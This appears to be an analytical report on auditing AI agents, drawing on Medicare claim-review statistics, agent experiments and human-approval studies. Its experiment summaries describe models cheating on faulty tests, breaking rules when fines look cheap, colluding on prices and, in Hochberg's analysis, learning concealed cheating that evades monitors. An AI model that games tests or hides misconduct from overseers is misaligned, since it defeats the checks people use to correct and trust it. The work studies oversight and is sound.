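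Hospitals kept these patients for observation, which Medicare treats as outpatient care, rather than sending them home. The Florida result therefore shows that changing a patient's status did little visible harm, but it is weaker evidence about patients who leave without treatment. Medicare may also have saved less than the fall in inpatient payments suggests, because it still had to pay for the observation. The Florida data did not include deaths. A separate comparison of hospitals found no effect on deaths among emergency patients, but Shi considers it only suggestive because Medicare's records of emergency visits are unreliable.

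### Why hospitals responded when ambulance companies did not

Lawsuits barely reduced unnecessary ambulance rides, partly because few companies faced one and many that did could not pay. Hospitals, by contrast, expected to keep billing Medicare, so an audit could change thousands of their later decisions. They could also repay what they owed, and they had good reason to expect an audit. A hospital with 3,000 admissions a year and a 2 percent audit rate would have had about 240 stays reviewed in 2011 alone. By 2020, auditors had examined at least one stay at 96 percent of hospitals.

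This explanation is plausible but untested, because nobody has tried routine audits on the ambulance companies. The two groups also differed in motive. Many of the ambulance companies were probably committing fraud, while a hospital may admit someone unnecessarily because the decision is difficult. Shi notes that hospitals took about two years to respond fully, whereas spending usually drops almost at once when the government acts against fraud. Hospitals seem to have needed time to change how they decided whom to admit.

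The threat of losing money also looks too small to explain the whole response. At the program's peak, auditors examined 4 percent of admissions. If they found overpayments in 37 percent of those, a typical stay had about a 1.5 percent chance of costing the hospital its payment, or an expected loss of about $130 on a payment of $8,600. The risk was higher for questionable stays, because the auditors looked for them, and fighting an audit also cost money. But part of the effect probably came from hospitals learning which admissions Medicare would reject. That matters for AI agents, because an overseer can use what it learns from an audit even if the audit carries no penalty for the agent.

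### Who responds to an audit of an agent

An audit that finds an AI agent did something harmful could change the behavior of the model, the operator (the company or person running the agent) and the developer that trained the model.

Like a hospital, the operator and developer can lose money and customers, and their decisions affect many later actions. A developer can also correct a fault for all its customers at once, which no hospital can do for other hospitals.

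An AI model usually starts a new session with no memory of earlier ones, so a penalty after one session cannot affect its behavior in the next unless someone mentions the penalty in the model's instructions or memory, or uses it in training. But an operator can tell the model at the start of a session that someone will review its work. If models behave better when told this, the prospect of an audit has some effect even without a penalty.

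### Telling a model that someone will check

Experiments in 2026 tested this by asking agents to write programs that passed a set of tests, at least one of which contradicted the task's specification. An agent could pass every test only by cheating, for example by adding a special rule that gave the answer needed to pass the faulty test.

*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) gave 60 such tasks to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, which cheated on 22 of them. It cheated on 8 when the instructions added that an AI reviewer would read the transcript, and on 6 when they said a person would review the work. Adding the sentence "This session is recorded" also reduced the number to 6. None of these notices clearly reduced its success on tasks it could complete honestly.

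Ozer and Nti (2026) found a much less consistent effect in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, which tested models from several companies. They told agents that a human auditor would review every file change. Across the five models in their planned test, this notice had no statistically significant effect after they corrected for testing several hypotheses. They later added two more models and looked at each model separately.

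| Model | Cheated without notice of human review | Cheated with notice |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Ghosh) | 37% | 10% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 75% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67% | 63% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 68% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 (Ozer and Nti) | 0% | 0% |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on more than a third of the tasks in one set and none in the other, so even one model's behavior depends heavily on the task and its instructions. An operator would have to test a notice on their own model and kind of work to know whether the notice is effective.

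It is also unclear whether the notices work by making detection seem likely. In Ghosh's experiment, the most effective sentence told the agent not to write special cases to pass tests, and did not mention a reviewer. With that sentence, cheating fell from 22 tasks to 1. In another version, Ghosh gave the agent a second command line and falsely described it as unrecorded. If the agent had been avoiding detection, it might have cheated there. It cheated on 4 of 60 tasks and never used the second command line to do so, though the experiment could have missed a modest shift. A notice of review may instead work by reminding the agent what its user would want.

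Telling AI agents that enforcement is weak can even make them comply less. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had twelve models recommend a supplier under a regulation that required environmental certification. The cheapest certified supplier cost $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. Ten of the models always complied when their instructions included only the requirement. When the instructions also said that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400, compliance fell in seven of the twelve models. Some of these drops were small enough to be due to chance, but Gemini 3 Flash fell from 100 percent to 34 percent. The models that complied less seem to have treated the fine as the price of breaking the rule.

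In the experiment, Gemini complied every time when told that a fine was likely and large. Some models also complied much more often when told that another company had been fined. But an overseer who audits 5 percent of actions may do better to state the rule and leave out the odds. This is a guess, because the experiment did not test a notice that gave the odds without a fine.

Two other experiments used actual penalties. In *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), two agents, both running a small DeepSeek model, set prices for competing firms. On a scale where 0 is full competition and 1 is the profit of a monopoly, they scored 0.44. Telling them they would be monitored reduced this to 0.28, and fines from a third agent reduced it to 0.39. The margins of error are wide enough that both reductions could be due to chance.

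*Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) describes a simulated town of agents that could steal, fight and set fires. In one of its studies, the median time between an agent's punishment and its next crime was one simulated hour. That figure mostly reflects one agent, which received 54 of the 57 punishments and had instructions that encouraged conflict. The other agents committed fewer crimes when reports were easier to prove, so the threat of punishment may have had some effect on them.

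These experiments tested announcements and penalties in artificial settings, mostly over short periods. Unlike Shi's study, they didn't measure how behavior in ordinary work changes when the real audit rate rises. They also can't show whether a notice would keep working if a model read it in thousands of sessions and nothing ever followed.

### From a finding to fewer repeats

When an operator finds a harmful action in a log, the simplest response is to change the agent's instructions, which does not rely on deterrence. This works best if the agent misunderstood what the user wanted. Ozer and Nti added a sentence telling the agent to follow the specification if a test contradicted it, and to report the conflict. With that sentence, none of the seven models cheated in any of 280 attempts, though five had cheated without it. An audit that revealed this confusion would have helped far more than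 a warning about the next audit.

Instructions are less reliable when another part of the task conflicts with them. Okamoto and colleagues told their models to obey the law whatever a user requested, then had users apply various kinds of pressure. The instruction raised compliance by 76 percentage points in one model and by only 7 in another. When a user mentioned an urgent deadline, only one of the twelve models obeyed the law every time, and several almost never did.

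Narrower permissions limit what an agent can do even if the model doesn't follow instructions. After an agent deletes a colleague's branch, the operator can give it an account that cannot delete anything on the shared server. This works whether the agent misread the request or followed hostile text in a file, but someone else must then do the legitimate deletions.

A blocking rule can be more selective, for instance by stopping an agent from deleting branches that other people created. Hyland-Wood and colleagues used software to refuse prohibited actions before they took effect. In 18 runs of the town, it refused all 341 attempted crimes. They were testing a system they had designed, and its success was close to guaranteed because the software could recognize a crime from the command the agent used. A misleading message would have been harder to recognize. An overseer can use audits to decide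 what to check in advance, as the hospitals that bought admission software did.

Further training changes the model itself, but it can teach the wrong lesson. Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, analyzes a developer that withholds the reward for a task whenever a monitor detects cheating. Suppose the monitor detects open cheating with probability d_O and concealed cheating with probability d_K, and concealment costs the model a share c of the reward. Concealed cheating then pays better than open cheating if:

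d_O − d_K > c

If the monitor detects 80 percent of open cheating and 30 percent of concealed cheating, and concealment reduces the payoff by a tenth of the full reward, open cheating earns an average of 20 percent of the full reward and concealed cheating earns 60 percent, before any other deductions. On tasks that the model expects to fail if it works honestly, training would favor concealment. The monitor would then raise fewer alarms, and the developer might think the problem was solved.

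This result is theoretical, and Hochberg identifies ways around it. The developer can remove the reward for cheating, for example by fixing the faulty test, or can reward the model for reporting that a task is impossible. A separate monitor not used in training can help show whether cheating has stopped or only become harder to see.

### How much behavior has to change

The earlier comparison of a gate with an audit assumed that the rate of harmful actions stays the same. In the large-loss case, where 1 action in 10,000 causes $5,000 of harm, auditing 5 percent of actions cost slightly more than it recovered. The audit would pay for itself if its findings reduced harmful actions by 0.6 percent, but it would have to reduce them by about 82 percent to cost as little as the gate.

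In the small-loss case, the same audit would always cost more than it saved, because it costs half a cent per action and the total harm averages only a fifth of a cent per action. An audit of 1 percent of actions would be worthwhile if it led to changes that prevented about half the harm. A corrected instruction could plausibly do that if most of the harm came from one misunderstanding. The coding experiments are a poor guide to how often this happens, because every task included the misunderstanding by design.

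## What a sample of actions can show

An overseer might review a sample of actions to estimate how often harm happens, to find an agent or provider that causes harm repeatedly, or to catch one particular harmful action. These purposes need very different samples. Medicare can estimate its national error rate by reviewing about 1 claim in 30,000, but that sample will almost certainly miss any given false claim.

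### Estimating how often harm happens

Suppose an overseer reviews n randomly chosen actions and finds none harmful. If a share p of all actions are harmful, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. That chance falls to 5 percent when p is about 3/n, so statisticians use 3/n as a 95 percent upper bound on the rate and call it the rule of three. After 3,000 clean actions, the overseer can be fairly confident that fewer than 1 action in 1,000 is harmful. Laplace's formula puts the rate at about 1 in 3,000 for the same sample, because it gives an average rather than an upper bound.

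A clean sample of 3,000 actions supports practically the same bound whether the agent took 100,000 actions or a billion. The bound depends heavily on the share of harmful actions the reviewer recognizes, r_a, and rises to 3/(n × r_a) when the reviewer misses some. If the reviewer notices 1 harmful action in 10, a clean sample of 3,000 rules out only rates above 1 percent.

When reviewers do find harm, the rate in the sample is the natural estimate, with a margin of error of about:

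2 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

A larger sample shrinks this margin, which matters most when an overseer wants to break the estimate down by category. According to CMS, the health department's inspector general estimated Medicare's error rate from 1996 to 2002 using about 6,000 claims. At an error rate of 6.55 percent, a simple random sample of that size has a margin of about 0.6 percentage points, which is small enough for a national figure. But if the inspector general had divided the claims evenly among 60 types of service, each type would have had only 100 claims and a margin of about 5 points, nearly as large as the error rate.

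CMS took over in 2003 and enlarged the sample so that it could report rates for each contractor and type of service. With the current 37,500 claims, the same calculation gives a margin of error of 0.3 percentage points nationally and 2 points for each of the 60 types. The real margins are wider because CMS calculates the rates in dollars, and some claims are worth far more than others.

### Repeat offenders and single events

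Catching a particular harmful action is much harder than estimating a rate. If an audit examines a share s of actions, its chance of catching at least one of k harmful ones is:

1 − (1 − s·r_a)^k

If an audit randomly samples 5 percent of an agent's actions and a reviewer recognizes every mistake in the sample, the audit has a 5 percent chance of catching a mistake the agent makes once. The chance of catching the mistake at least once rises to 51 percent if the agent makes it 14 times and 92 percent if the agent makes it 50 times. An audit of this size is a good way to find an agent that keeps making the same mistake, but it will usually miss a serious mistake that happens only once.

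The sample Medicare uses to estimate its error rate is too small to find repeat offenders. If a provider submitted 1,000 false claims in a year, there would be about a 3 percent chance that the sample included any of them. An overseer who wants to find repeat offenders should sample from each provider instead of from the whole pool of claims. CMS did this after errors in home health care rose sharply, according to GAO's *Medicare Claim Review Programs Could Be Improved with Additional Prepayment Reviews* (2016). It had a contractor review five claims from every home health agency in the country, more than 50,000 claims in all.

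If half of an agency's claims contained errors, there was a 97 percent chance that a sample of five would include at least one with an error, but the chance was still 41 percent if only a tenth of its claims had errors. A single error was therefore a reason to look at more claims, but only weak evidence of a more serious problem.

AI agents that run the same model with the same instructions tend to share their faults, so an overseer can treat thousands of sessions as the repeated behavior of one agent. A fault that causes harm in 1 session in 1,000 would cause it in about 50 of 50,000 sessions. An audit of a random 5 percent of sessions would miss nearly all of the harmful ones but have a 92 percent chance of catching at least one, which would reveal the fault.

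The formula assumes that every harmful action gives the reviewer an independent chance to notice something. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) provides evidence that this is too optimistic. An AI auditor read 110 faulty programs that had passed the tests it could see but failed tests it could not see. One reading caught 10.7 percent of them. Eight readings would have caught about 60 percent if each had been an independent chance, but they caught 30 percent because the auditor tended to miss the same programs each time. Similarly, if an agent repeats a kind of harm that the reviewer does not recognize, 50 occurrences may be no easier to catch than one.

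### Rare and severe harm

A small sample is of little use against rare, severe harm. It will almost certainly miss such harm, and finding none does not show that the risk is low enough.

| Harm rate to rule out | Clean reviews needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 300 million |

Suppose a certain mistake would cost $1 million, and the overseer wants to show that it adds less than a cent to the average cost of an action. The mistake would have to occur in fewer than 1 in 100 million actions. Showing that would take 300 million reviews, which at 10 cents each would cost $30 million, as much as 30 such mistakes. The developer would probably also replace the model long before the overseer finished.

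A sample can give some warning of a disaster if the same cause also produces milder mistakes. An agent that occasionally deletes the wrong test file might one day delete the wrong customer database, and the test file deletions are common enough to appear in a sample. But some disasters have no milder version, and a sample cannot show that those are unlikely.

### Choosing what to review by risk

Reviewers find much more when they choose suspicious items than when they choose at random. In fiscal 2014, CMS estimated that Medicare paid nearly $46 billion improperly on 1.2 billion claims, or about $38 per claim. Recovery auditors chose their own targets from types of claim that CMS had approved, and in 2013 and 2014 they found an average of $2,278 per review, about 60 times as much.

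However, the auditors, who were paid a share of the recoveries, chose targets that paid well. In 2013 they found an average of $3,085 in each hospital inpatient claim they reviewed after payment, and $308 in each physician claim. The table uses GAO's figures to compare their choices with the results of the random sample.

| Type of claim | Share of recovery auditors' reviews, 2013 | Share of payments that were improper, fiscal 2012 | Share of all improper payments, fiscal 2012 |
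|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital inpatient | 78% | 7% | 28% |
| Physician and similar | 8% | 10% | 30% |
| Medical equipment | 3% | 66% | 22% |
| Home health | 2% | 6% | 4% |

In the random sample, hospitals accounted for 28 percent of improper payments and medical equipment for 22 percent. But inpatient claims made up about 96 percent of the money that the auditors' postpayment reviews identified in 2013, and medical equipment made up about 1 percent. Anyone who relied on those reviews would have concluded that almost all improper payments were for hospital claims.

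CMS officials partly defended the auditors' choices, noting that they had concentrated on short hospital stays and that 36 percent of payments for stays of a day or less were improper. Even so, CMS later raised the auditors' fees for equipment claims and sought a separate national auditor for equipment, home health and hospice care.

A risk score trained on earlier findings can keep directing reviewers to the places where they found harm before. They then find more harm there and don't learn what they are missing elsewhere. People who know how the score works can also keep their actions just below the threshold for review. Adding a random sample of low-scoring actions addresses both problems, because every action then has some chance of being reviewed.

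The random part also lets the overseer estimate the total. Each harmful action that reviewers find represents 1/π harmful actions in the log, where π is the chance that the audit would examine it. Suppose reviewers examine all 10,000 high-risk actions in a log of a million actions, and a random 1 percent of the low-risk ones. They find 40 harmful actions among the high-risk actions and 3 in the random sample. Those 3 represent about 300 in the low-risk group, so the estimated total is 340. Without the random part, the overseer would have reported 40. The estimate of 300 is very uncertain because it depends on only 3 findings. The true number in the low-risk group could be anywhere from about 60 to 880, but even 60 is more than the 40 found among the high-risk actions.

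Medicare uses the two kinds of audit together. CMS and its contractors study each year's random sample to decide which services to examine more closely. The review of five claims from every home health agency began because the random sample showed the rise in errors.

### What a review costs

GAO calculated the cost of Medicare's postpayment reviews by two kinds of contractor, the recovery auditors and the supplemental medical review contractor. The latter is a single firm that CMS pays to study particular services or providers across the country.

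| 2013 and 2014 combined | Recovery auditors | Supplemental contractor |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 1,980,113 | 178,167 |
| Cost to CMS per review | $158 | $256 |
| Improper payments identified per review | $2,278 | $1,845 |
| Improper payments identified per dollar | $14 | $7 |

The recovery auditors' figure, which makes them look twice as efficient, mostly reflects their contracts. A firm that keeps 9 to 17.5 percent of what it recovers brings in roughly $6 to $11 per dollar of fees, however hard or easy the work is. The $14 is higher, probably because GAO counted everything the auditors identified, including money Medicare never collected.

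The supplemental contractor's results depended on which studies it was assigned. It identified $25 in improper payments for each dollar it cost in 2013, and $4 in 2014. Most of the 2013 figure came from two studies of hospital claims, which cost less than $1 million and identified more than $160 million. A later study of nearly 50,000 claims for diabetic test strips from 500 suppliers cost more than $23 million and identified about $63 million, or less than $3 per dollar.

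Reviewing randomly chosen claims would have done much worse. At $158 per review, Medicare would have lost about $120 on each one in fiscal 2014, not counting any savings from deterrence. The error-rate program is worthwhile only because of what CMS learns from it.

GAO could not calculate an equivalent figure for prepayment review, partly because some of the 16 regional contractors did not record their costs. The savings were harder to measure because nobody finishes processing a claim that a reviewer denies before payment, so Medicare never calculates what it would have paid. To estimate the savings, nine contractors used the amount Medicare allows for the service, five used what Medicare had paid for similar claims, and two used the provider's bill. CMS officials believed that all 16 were using the bill, which often overstates the savings.

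Better records would fix the cost figures, but the savings from any gate would still be hard to measure. An auditor who finds a harmful agent action can often measure the damage, but when a classifier blocks an action, the overseer has to guess what it would have done.

### How 78 claims became $112 million

Reviewing every small claim would cost more than the claims are worth, so payers sometimes use extrapolation. They review a sample and demand repayment for the estimated errors in all the claims it represents. CMS officials told GAO that Medicare does not use extrapolation often, but that it works well for providers who submit many small claims with a high error rate.

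In 2026, CMS used extrapolation against a whole state. The federal government pays part of the cost of each state's Medicaid program, and Minnesota had already paid its providers when CMS questioned the claims. In February, CMS (2026) paused $259 million for services from July through September 2025. It cited $164 million in categories with "questionable variances" and $80 million in claims from providers it had marked as high risk through data analysis. Minnesota could either document the claims, including through reviews of samples, or give up the money. CMS (2026) offered the same choice in April when it questioned claims from another quarter.

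On November 6, CMS permanently refused to reimburse more than $112 million of the $259 million. The Minnesota Department of Human Services (2026) says that CMS reviewed 330 claims from a quarter that had more than 6 million high-risk claims, and disallowed 78, worth about $112,000. CMS then extrapolated from that result to a total about 1,000 times as large.

State officials say CMS has not explained how it chose the 330 claims or calculated the total, and has ignored requests for information. They also say the errors were in paperwork, such as missing signatures, dates and addresses.

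The federal government holds that Minnesota must be able to show it spent the money properly. *CMS blocks $112M in Medicaid funding to Minnesota* (The Hill, 2026) reports that CMS called the claims "unallowable" and cited dozens of cases with missing documents or mismatched dates. *Federal government denies $112M in Minnesota Medicaid reimbursements* (Ape, 2026) quotes a CMS spokesperson who called holding states accountable for following federal requirements "central" to protecting taxpayers. CMS had been raising concerns about fraud in the state's housing program since July 2024, according to its notice in the Federal Register (2026).

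The multiplier is not a good objection by itself, because any sample that contains a thousandth of the money will produce a multiplier of about a thousand. A sample of 330 claims may also be large enough. If CMS chose the claims at random, 78 errors in 330 means an error rate of about 24 percent, with a margin of about 5 percentage points. The margin in dollars could be much wider if a few expensive claims made up most of the total. A payer can allow for that by demanding only the low end of the dollar range.

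The state has a stronger case when it asks how CMS chose the claims. A sample supports conclusions only about the group it was randomly drawn from. If CMS picked the 330 claims because they looked suspicious, it can recover the money for those but has no basis for assuming the rest are equally bad.

The published total also doesn't match a simple extrapolation from the sample. Errors of $112,000 in 330 claims average about $339 per claim. Across 6 million claims, that would be about $2 billion, roughly 18 times what CMS disallowed and far more than it had paused. CMS may have extended the result to a smaller group of claims, sampled expensive claims more heavily and adjusted for it, or used a cautious estimate. Each could be reasonable, but nobody can check the total without knowing which method CMS used.

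The two sides also disagree about what an error means. CMS is right that a missing signature can hide the fact that a service never took place, and a payer who ignored missing records would make fraud easy. But many unsigned records are for real services. In its regular program of random Medicaid reviews, CMS recovers overpayments one claim at a time and does not recover payments it considers only "technically improper". That program found an error rate of about 2 percent in Minnesota, and 1.3 percent for the state's fee-for-service claims, according to Georgetown CCF's *CMS Quietly Releases Medicaid State Improper Payment Rates for 2025* (2026). These rates are compatible with a rate of 24 percent among high-risk claims, which could easily be much worse than average.

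Minnesota has 60 days to appeal, and a ruling may take years. KFF's *CMS' New Approach to Federal Medicaid Spending in Cases of Potential Fraud* reports that CMS issued Florida a disallowance of more than $97 million in 2016 and that the appeals board ruled on it in 2021. If Minnesota loses, it may have to ask providers to return the money, The Hill reports. State officials expect the uncertainty to continue, according to MPR News, because CMS has yet to decide about another $350 million that it has paused for later quarters.

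A company that pays for an AI agent could have the same argument with the agent's developer if their contract makes the developer pay for mistakes and the company reviews only a sample of the log. The two sides could avoid much of it by agreeing in advance on how to draw the sample, what counts as a mistake and how to calculate the total.

### Three ways to audit a million agent actions

AI changes the cost of an audit because a model can read every action in a log. Suppose an agent has taken a million actions, 100 of them harmful. A person paid $60 an hour takes two minutes to review an action, so each review costs $2. The person recognizes 90 percent of the harmful actions they review. A model reads about 2,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per action. At an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, that costs a fifth of a cent. The model flags 83 percent of harmful actions and 0.4 percent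 of acceptable ones, as Anthropic's classifier did.

| Audit | Cost | Harmful actions people confirm | Cost per confirmed action |
|---|---|---|---|
| People read a random 1% | $20,000 | about 0.9 | $22,000 |
| A model reads everything | $2,000 | none | |
| A model reads everything, and people check its flags and 5,000 random other actions | $20,200 | about 75 | $270 |

The combined audit costs almost the same as having people read actions at random, and it finds about 83 times as much harm. In the large-loss case, where each harmful action costs $5,000 and the overseer can recover a tenth of that, the audit would recover more than it costs. In the small-loss case, it would recover only $18 per action and lose money.

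The model's audit is cheap, but only 83 of its 4,083 flags are right, so it would be unfair to punish a user or withdraw an agent because of a single flag. The flags are also a poor way to estimate the harm rate. In principle, the overseer can subtract the expected number of false flags from the total to estimate the number of harmful actions. But if the model's false positive rate were 0.39 percent and the overseer believed it was 0.40, the overseer would subtract about 4,000 false flags from a total of about 3,983 and get a negative number.

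These results don't depend much on the price of the model. At $10 per million tokens, the combined audit would cost about $38,000, or $510 per confirmed action. The false positive rate matters more, because people have to check every flag.

Dong's results suggest that a model could do much worse on harm that is difficult to recognize. Eight readings caught 30 percent of the faulty programs but also flagged 16 percent of the correct ones. At those rates, a model reading this log eight times would produce about 160,000 flags, only 30 of them correct. A flagged action would be less than twice as likely to be harmful as one chosen at random. The combined audit would cost about $346,000, or nearly $13,000 per confirmed action. The comparison is unfavorable to the model because Dong chose programs that had already passed a set of tests, and many harmful actions are easier to recognize than the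 faults in those programs.

The auditor's instructions also greatly affected how many faults it caught. When Dong added a sentence telling the auditor to look for problems that the visible tests did not cover, the number of faulty programs it flagged in one reading rose from 10 to 25 out of 56. False alarms seemed to rise too, though this could have been due to chance. An overseer should therefore measure both error rates again after changing an auditor's instructions.

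If people found nothing harmful among the 5,000 unflagged actions sampled at random in the combined audit, the model could still have missed as many as 660 harmful ones. The simple random audit gives a better estimate, because finding nothing harmful in 10,000 random actions would limit the total to about 330. An overseer who cares mainly about measurement might prefer the simple random audit, even though it would find fewer harmful actions.

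The overseer can measure the model's catch rate with less work by planting harmful actions in a copy of the log. If the overseer planted 200 and the model flagged 166, the catch rate would be 83 percent, with a margin of error of about 5 percentage points. This works only for kinds of harm the overseer has thought of, so the random reviews are still necessary.

Anthropic's review of flagged Claude Code sessions in May and June 2026 included no random sample, at least as the company described it. Reviewing flagged sessions was a reasonable way to study the harm that its safety systems had detected. But like the recovery auditors' findings, the results could not show how much harm there was in unflagged sessions.

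Simple software checks can catch some of what a model misses. In one of Dong's experiments, software compared the numbers in scientific reports with the files they came from. It flagged all 49 reports that disagreed with their files, but none of the 25 in which someone had falsified both the report and the files so that they matched. The AI auditor flagged 23 of those 25. In another experiment, with 140 faulty pieces of data, software flagged 92, the AI auditor flagged 65, and together they found 112. The overseer could use software to search an agent's log for every deletion or payment above a certain size, and use the model to judge whether the user had asked for it.

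## People approving agent actions one by one

A person answering a permission prompt has to decide before the action runs, often in the middle of other work, while someone reading a log afterward can take their time and see how each action turned out. In a test that Anthropic published in August 2026, people answering prompts stopped only about one in seven dangerous commands.

### What a prompt asks of a person

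To answer an approval prompt well, a person has to work out what the proposed command will do and whether the task requires it. The command alone may not make either clear. For example, "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever code is in that file, which the agent may have just edited.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of agents damaging files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had chosen to approve everything automatically, and in 31, the approval prompt had shown a command without making its effect on files clear. A few involved both.

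*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that the information a person needs to judge an action may be elsewhere in the session rather than in the action itself. For example, sending a report to a client is harmless unless the agent pasted another client's data into it an hour earlier.

The number of approval prompts depends on the user's settings, but the number of actions allows a rough estimate. In *AgentLogs* (2026), a collection of records from agents running on GitHub, the average session had about 46 tool calls, and 37 percent of them involved the shell. Sessions in *TraceLab* (2026) averaged more than nine user requests with about 11 tool calls each, or roughly 100 calls in all. If the same share of those involved the shell, and the software asked for approval of each shell call, the user would answer about 37 prompts in an average session. A developer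 interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

### One dangerous command among many

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew only that it was a coding study. Partway through each session, which took place in an environment built for the study, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving the command did no damage because only the prompt's text had changed. Anthropic also ran its automated check, the classifier behind auto mode, on the same commands.

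The testers stopped 13.6 percent of the commands and the automated check stopped 89 percent. Anthropic reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out the rest of this table.

| | Automated check blocked | Automated check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Using human approval and the classifier together would have stopped only six more commands than the classifier alone. People caught 5 percent of the commands that the classifier missed and 15 percent of those it caught, so the commands it missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too.

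Testers did worse as sessions went on. They stopped about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The decline looks like approval fatigue, but it could also reflect which testers reached the later prompts. Anthropic does not explain how the vendor chose when to insert the dangerous command, and testers who approve quickly may get through more prompts, so the late group could have included more careless people. Fatigue also can't fully explain why testers missed dangerous commands, because they approved about five in six even early in a session.

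The earlier comparison assumed an 83 percent catch rate. In the large-loss case, where 1 action in 10,000 causes $5,000 of harm, a prompt was better than a 5 percent audit if the person answered within about 25 seconds. At a catch rate of 13.6 percent, the person would have to answer within about 4 seconds, and at a catch rate of 5 percent, within little more than 1 second. Few people could read and understand an unfamiliar command that fast.

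### How far to trust the result

Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the study in the announcement that made auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the result. Another group should repeat the test.

The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose if the agent damaged it. Developers may well be more careful with their own projects. But the testers knew someone was evaluating them, which probably made them more careful than usual. Anthropic does not report who chose the dangerous commands. If they resembled the examples its engineers used to develop the classifier, the 89 percent figure would be too high. Anthropic also does not report how often testers refused safe commands, so the study gives no false positive rate for people.

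Sampling error is small, about 2 percentage points for the human figure. Developers would have to be more than six times as good at spotting danger in their own projects to match the classifier. The exact rate could be quite different elsewhere, but it would be surprising if ordinary clicking through prompts were a strong check.

Anthropic's comparison of real sessions, from its review of flagged sessions in May and June 2026, is much weaker evidence. Among the flagged sessions, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database.

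Users had chosen which mode to work in, and some choose manual approval because the work is risky. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about its customers, describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who uses auto mode for most work but verifies each call by hand when changing production systems. Another engineer, at the self-driving company Nuro, goes back to approving actions himself when the agent reviews a colleague's code on his behalf. Serious harm could therefore be more common in manual sessions even if the approval prompts worked well.

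The percentages are also shares of only the flagged sessions. If the safety systems had flagged 1 in 1,000 manual sessions and 1 in 300 auto mode sessions, the rate of serious harm would have been 6.3 per 100,000 manual sessions and 8 per 100,000 auto mode sessions, reversing the result. Anthropic did not publish what share of sessions was flagged in each mode.

### What a 97 percent approval rate means

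Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts, though it earlier put the figure at 93 percent. But users reject 39 percent of plans, in which the agent describes what it intends to do before it starts.

Many users avoid the prompts. About 48 percent of active command-line users had broad allow rules by June 2026, and 62 percent of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks turned off.

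Many users may be clicking by reflex, as Anthropic suggests based on this high approval rate, but the rate is poor evidence of it. If 1 action in 10,000 is harmful, a reviewer who refused every harmful action and nothing else would approve 99.99 percent of prompts, more than real users do. Users must therefore refuse many harmless actions, perhaps because they dislike the agent's approach. A user could approve 97 percent of actions whether they caught every harmful one or none.

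The contrast with plans is also less striking than it looks. One plan can cover many actions, and a user with an independent 3 percent chance of refusing each action would refuse at least one in a series of 16 about 39 percent of the time. Users may also reject a plan just to ask for changes. The figures suggest that people engage with plans, but not that they are better at noticing danger in them.

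### Doctors who override drug alerts

Hospitals have had a similar problem for much longer. When a doctor orders a drug, software may warn that the dose is too high or that the patient is allergic. Doctors usually override the warning, which is much like approving an agent's prompt. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, found override rates between 46 and 96 percent. The share of overrides that experts considered appropriate ranged from 29 to 100 percent.

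To tell good overrides from bad ones, someone has to examine individual cases. Park, Chae and colleagues (2022), in *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses*, did this for 382 alerts in a Seoul hospital's emergency department. A physician, a pharmacist and a nurse read the patients' records and judged whether each alert and the doctor's response to it were appropriate.

| | Appropriate response | Inappropriate response | Unclear |
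|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant alert | 13 | 15 | 0 |
| Irrelevant alert | 340 | 8 | 6 |

Doctors overrode 93 percent of the alerts, and 92 percent of their responses were appropriate. But only 28 of the alerts were relevant, and doctors ignored 15 of those. A doctor who ignored every alert without reading it would have responded appropriately about 93 percent of the time, slightly more often than the real doctors did.

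These rates do not apply to all drug alerts, because Park and colleagues chose 20 kinds that doctors often overrode. The reviewers also disagreed fairly often before they agreed on a joint verdict. Still, the study separates whether most alerts deserve to be ignored from whether people notice the few that don't, while an approval rate mixes the two.

In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) examined why attention falls among 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York. The clinicians typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year about vaccines, tests and other recommended care. They were 30 percent less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder per visit. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats for the same patient.

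Time alone seemed to matter less, since acceptance of new reminders did not fall steadily in the months after the clinics introduced them. This favors sending fewer and less repetitive requests over redesigning old ones to look new. But Ancker and colleagues cite another study in which the response rate for an alert about clinical trials fell from about 50 to 35 percent over 36 weeks.

### Other tests of people supervising agents

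People have done much better than Anthropic's testers in some settings. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. People who reviewed each action individually blocked about 60 percent of the actions that overreached.

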